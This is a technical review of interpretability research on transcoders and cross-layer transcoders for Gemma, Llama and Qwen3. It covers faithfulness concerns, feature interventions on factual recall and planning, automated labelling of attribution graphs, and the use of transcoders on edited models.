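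Transcoders also remain better than neurons at reconstruction. Keeping only the most active neurons on each token gives a much worse FVU than using a transcoder. Adding a trained linear correction brought the neurons' KL divergence below the transcoders', but did not do the same for FVU. The KL comparison was somewhat unfair because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to match the MLP output. A fairer test would fine-tune both.

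Some features combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 respond, but each also responds to unrelated things such as "transparent" or "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features that fired only on "red", and their decoders were close to weighted sums of four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such combinations. They tested only small changes to the input, not larger interventions, and did not have people rate the features systematically.

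### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

The Copenhagen example raised the possibility that CLTs leave out steps the model takes. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the usual training method encourages these omissions.

They demonstrate it on a tiny network they built by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which equals 1 only when a is +1 and b is −1. The second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if the inputs in both pairs differ. The calculation needs both steps, so the network can't compute the answer if the connection between the layers is cut.

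Lange and colleagues then trained a PLT and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the network perfectly, and the PLT kept its two-step calculation. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features. It replaced the calculation with a lookup table, in which four first-layer features each recognised one of the four inputs with a positive answer and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output.

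The reason is that sparsity constraints favor adding decoders to a feature over adding more features. In a TopK CLT, an active feature counts once toward the limit, however many layers it writes to. ReLU and JumpReLU CLTs usually have a penalty based on the length of all the feature's decoders joined into one vector. Four decoders of length 1 then contribute √4 = 2, while four separate features would contribute 4. Training can therefore favor doing the work early and skipping the intermediate features.

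Similar signs appear in real language models. In a CLT that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a matching set of PLTs had about the same number in every layer. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared Hanna and Piotrowski's CLT with Google's PLTs over several dozen prompts. Features at all depths contributed to the top prediction with the PLTs, but nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers with the CLT. The CLT they tested was probably the 2.5M one, because they call it "CLT-HP", and the Neuronpedia page for Hanna and Piotrowski's sets uses that name for a CLT with 98,000 features per layer.

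The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The PLT graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, combined with features that promote forms of "sell". The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb features, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation. When Lange and colleagues suppressed the verb features, the model wrote "selling" instead. The same intervention had a similar effect when they gave the model a licence they had invented.

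This favours the PLT account, but nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may really have memorised the phrase, in which case the PLTs would be adding steps that don't exist. PLTs can make such errors. A toy example in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, shows that an ordinary transcoder can learn a different mechanism from the one used by a two-neuron network that computes absolute values.

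When the work first appeared online, one reader asked whether a shortcut matters if it always gives the right output, and suggested looking for new inputs on which the toy CLT fails. Lange liked the suggestion but replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input and still be different methods. Another reader had trained CLTs on Qwen3 with a separate penalty for each layer's decoder, the remedy that Lange and colleagues considered most promising. The change made little difference to how the active features were spread across the layers. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that the penalty may not be the main cause.

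Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for related evidence in the 426k Gemma CLT and the Llama CLT. For each feature, they calculated the share of its output that goes to layers after its own, measured by the squared length of its decoders. The more a feature resembled a neuron, the smaller this share tended to be, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. Features unlike any neuron typically sent more than 80% of their output to subsequent layers, while a distinct group of neuron-like features in the later layers sent around half.

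They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's real computation. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because it would also appear if CLTs worked as intended. A feature that correctly combines computation spread over several MLP layers would write to many layers, and there would be no reason to expect it to resemble any one neuron.

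## What research has found with the weights

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Hanna and colleagues used the 2.5M CLT to check whether Gemma-2-2B reaches an answer in steps. The model completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a direct link between the two cities, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital. Anthropic had already found the two-step route in its own models. Gemma's attribution graph contained Texas features at the "Dallas" token, and a graph for the same sentence about Oakland contained California features.

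They then tested this reading on the Dallas prompt by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably the value on the Oakland prompt. They made the change at layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the altered features to have an effect. The five likeliest next tokens changed as follows:

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin (0.441) | Sacramento (0.303) |
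| 2 | not (0.077) | San (0.112) |
| 3 | the (0.053) | Austin (0.087) |
| 4 | Texas (0.041) | not (0.077) |
| 5 | Fort (0.036) | the (0.041) |

The top answer changed to California's capital rather than one of its larger cities, which fits the two-step account. But "San" rose to second place, so the California features probably also promote Californian place names in general.

The prompt's wording differs between the paper's text and its figure. The figure, which gives the probabilities, uses "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The Neuronpedia graph linked from the paper also seems to come from a different set of weights. All 21 features highlighted in it have indices below 16,384, which would be very unlikely in a CLT with 98,304 features per layer.

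Hanna and colleagues also used the repackaged Gemma Scope set on the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the features for Spanish to −2 times their usual values throughout generation, the model wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics" instead.

### Labelling whole graphs

In these examples, someone had to read the graph and group its features by hand, which can take an experienced person about two hours per prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automated the grouping and repeated the Dallas experiment on thousands of pairs. They also used the 2.5M Gemma CLT, though they call the model both Gemma-2-2B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it.

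For each graph, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts involved, and the program records where each feature fires most strongly. One feature in the Dallas graph peaked on "is", which alone doesn't show what the feature does. On the other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", usually just before "capital", so fixed rules labelled it as a feature that makes the model say "capital". The rules sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)".

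To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the feature groups for one entity and amplified the matching groups for another. They counted the intervention as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. One control used random features, with the same number at each layer. The other used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels.

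| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Users should expect lower success rates for labelled groups in practice, because Birardi and Paulo counted only the best result for each pair. They tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features (or their equivalents) and searched for a better strength when the default failed. Changing all three groups was the best choice for only 15% of state pairs. But they also searched over strengths for the controls, and on the first two tasks the gap between labelled groups and controls is too large to be explained by selecting the best result.

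In three of the four tasks, intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the labelled groups did. Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from giving its original answer, so in the Dallas example, the model becoming less likely to say "Austin" is weak evidence that the labels are right. The stronger evidence is that it becomes more likely to say "Sacramento".

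The automatic labels did about as well as human ones. With Texas as the target, they succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 for the groups from Neuronpedia's hand-labelled Dallas graph. This compares only the target labels, because the automatic method labelled the source state in both cases. The comparison may also involve two different sets of transcoders, since the hand-labelled graph, judging by its feature numbers, seems to use a narrower set.

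Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 describe features from the 426k Gemma CLT and the Llama CLT, and GPT-5 mini grade the descriptions, at about 2.4 cents per feature. A typical prompt activated about 5,200 features in the Gemma CLT. Doing this for all of them would cost $122, while doing it for only the 100 most important cost at most $2.35.

Keeping fewer features also gave better descriptions. The clarity score measures how well a feature's activations separate texts written to fit its description from other texts. On a Python documentation task, average clarity for Gemma fell from 0.77 with 50 features per prompt to 0.62 with 100. But cutting to 50 can remove part of the explanation. One feature, which fired on the "and" in "Arthur and Ruby" and marked the two names as a pair, was kept only with 100 features.

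### Planning ahead in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen used all five Qwen3 sets to ask whether a model settles on a word before writing it. Other researchers had shown that a model's internal state often predicts words it will write later. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this isn't enough to show planning, because it would also be true of a model that only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6. They set two causal conditions: an internal representation of a word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning).

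The main test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. The model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it must already represent the noun that follows. Of the 458 items in the dataset, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". All the models did well on "a", the more common article, so the "an" items are the informative ones.

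| Qwen3 model | Share of "an" items correct | Active features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | None (always "a") | Few |
| 4B and 8B | Intermediate, rising with size | Many when correct, far fewer when wrong |
| 14B | Over 80% | Many, whether correct or wrong |

In the 14B model's graph for this sentence, features for accounting activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen searched automatically for such planning features by selecting those active on the last token of the prompt that either promote the expected noun or respond to texts containing it. Setting these features to zero reduced the probability of "an" on items the model had answered correctly. Multiplying them by 5 raised that probability sharply on items the model had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on items that call for "a".

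In one of two controls, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing them occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them by 5 did not help, so the improvement does not come from just any disturbance to the model. Matching the random features for influence, as Birardi and Paulo did in one of their controls, would have been a stricter test.

The other control tests a simpler explanation, that an "accountant" feature promotes the word "an" without any planning because their output directions happen to be similar. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the planning features by 5 while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only direct effects on the output. This hurt as often as it helped, so most of the benefit must pass through later features, as the graphs suggest.

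The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. A second task with 360 items makes this less likely. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose "is" because the answer will be 1, and "is 1 dog" is not a fixed expression. The results were similar, and models of 8B and larger scored perfectly. Results were much weaker on a Spanish task with "el" and "la". No model got more than 60% of the "la" items right, and the graphs contained few planning features.

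### Little sign of planning in rhymes

Writing a rhyming couplet gives a model more opportunity to plan. In Anthropic's case study, a "rabbit" feature was active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model began the second line, and it influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 on 985 opening lines, which they generated with the 32B model to avoid memorised poems. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time.

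The graphs suggest that the larger models do most of the computation for the rhyme near the end of the second line. There, features for an approaching line ending lead the model to attend back to the end of the first line. This brings forward features for that ending's sound, such as "-ayed", which promote a rhyming word.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the sound features at the end of a couplet's first line with those from another couplet, multiplying the old features by −3 and the new ones by 7. The 8B and 14B models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, a considerable effect given that they often fail to rhyme at all.

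If the model planned backward from the new rhyme, the earlier words in the second line would also prepare for it. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering, then had the steered model finish both. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. Steering had changed the intermediate words, but apparently not in a way that made the rhyme easier to reach.

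There are hints of planning over shorter distances. In the 14B model, a feature for "night" is sometimes active before the model writes "in the night". Amplifying such features partway through children's stories sometimes produced whole phrases, such as "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the word the feature represents, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to fit it.

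### Is it safe to compare model sizes?

The Qwen3 14B set has a lower replacement score than the 8B set, which makes it harder to compare graphs across model sizes.

This doesn't affect the task scores, which Hanna and Ameisen measured without transcoders. The small models could also work out the answers even when they failed. On the dog task, they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

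The main finding about features also looks reliable. Incomplete transcoders should hide planning features in the 14B model, yet those features appeared most consistently in that model. The smallest models have far more transcoder features relative to their input size, so narrow transcoders are unlikely to explain why they had so few planning features. The interventions are also fairly robust, because they add a change to the real MLP output and leave the rest intact. A poor transcoder would more often cause Hanna and Ameisen to miss features than to see effects that aren't there.

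Comparing the share of influence that flows through planning features across model sizes is riskier, because error nodes take up more of the graph in the larger models. Comparing correct and incorrect answers from the same model is safer. On "an" items, more influence passed through planning features when the model was right.

The negative results are the least certain. If the 14B model did plan whole lines, the features responsible could be in the error nodes. Hanna and Ameisen also say that their rule for finding sound features missed many of them.

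One of the smaller experiments suggests that the transcoders miss relevant features. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", so the correct measure word depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. Swapping planning features between ten sentences changed the measure word as intended in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models. When everything between those features and the output was held fixed, the effect was about half as large. The rest must pass through later MLP layers, but the graphs often contained no features for the specific measure word. Those features are probably in the error nodes.

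Hanna and Ameisen also mention a search by Nainani and colleagues (2025) for planning circuits in Gemma-2-2B, which concerned code.

### Using the weights on a changed model

Some researchers apply these transcoders to models other than the ones the transcoders were trained on. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) did this to find the features involved in a fact. They used MEMIT, which overwrites a fact by adjusting some of the MLP weights, to make Gemma-2-2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They drew graphs for the original and edited models with the same 426k CLT and looked for features that had changed.

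The features that disappeared included ones for the Louvre and the French Revolution. The new ones included features for Rome, Caesar's legions and rival popes, so the edit seems to have added associations with Rome as well as the name.

Across 500 edits, though, so much changed that the raw comparison was of little use. Features that were inactive before the edit made up 94% of the edited graphs. Friedman and Song kept only changes larger than those on prompts about unrelated subjects, which left 14% of the features in the edited graphs and 3% of those in the originals.

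The selected features were tested on 24 edits by changing them in the unedited model. Without the filter, amplifying the top 5% raised the score of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. For suppressing the old answer, the two selections did about equally well without the filter (−42.4 and −41.3), and influence alone did better with it (−35.3 against −24.8). An ordinary attribution graph is therefore about as good as the method for finding the features behind an answer the model already gives.

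The damage to the transcoder matters more to other users. After a single edit, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about other subjects. Training the CLT further on general text from the edited model did not restore the score.

This is a reason for caution about *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used the repackaged Gemma Scope transcoders on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, although they were made for the base model. Instruction tuning changes far more than one fact, and the paper doesn't report how well the transcoders still fit.

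Researchers tried to predict whether a line of code is correct from the shape of its attribution graph. For each line that Gemma wrote, they generated a graph and reduced it to a list of numbers, such as the count of active features, the influence of error nodes and the density of connections. A classifier trained on these numbers reached an AUC of 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. Methods based on the model's confidence or hidden states scored at most 0.59. Even so, the Python classifier would have to flag 78% of the correct lines to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

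The way the code was labeled may also explain the result. GPT-4o judged the code without running it and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong too. Wrong lines therefore tend to come late in a program. The number of active features grows with the length of the text, so the classifier could do fairly well just by detecting late lines. The AUC rose from about 0.80 to 0.92 on longer programs, which would fit this explanation. Comparing the classifier with one given only the line number would help test it.

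The patterns did not transfer well between programming languages either. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored between 0.53 and 0.62. He and colleagues also describe fixing a bug in a binary search by switching off one feature, after which the model wrote "high = mid - 1" instead of "high = mid". This suggests a single feature can matter for a bug, but one example is little evidence of how often such repairs would work.

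### Newer open transcoders

Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen3 to focus on the effects of scale. They thought comparisons with other model families would be valuable, but noted that similarly capable models lacked transcoders. Google's Gemma Scope 2 now fills part of that gap, with transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Its transcoders for the 12B model have a somewhat better replacement score than those for Qwen3 14B.

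The company BluelightAI has published CLTs for Qwen3. Hanna and Piotrowski released only per-layer transcoders for these models, so researchers can now compare the two designs within the same family. Other open sets were trained with CLT-Forge, a library for training CLTs. Researchers who work on an edited or fine-tuned model can use the library to train transcoders on that model instead of using a set made for another.
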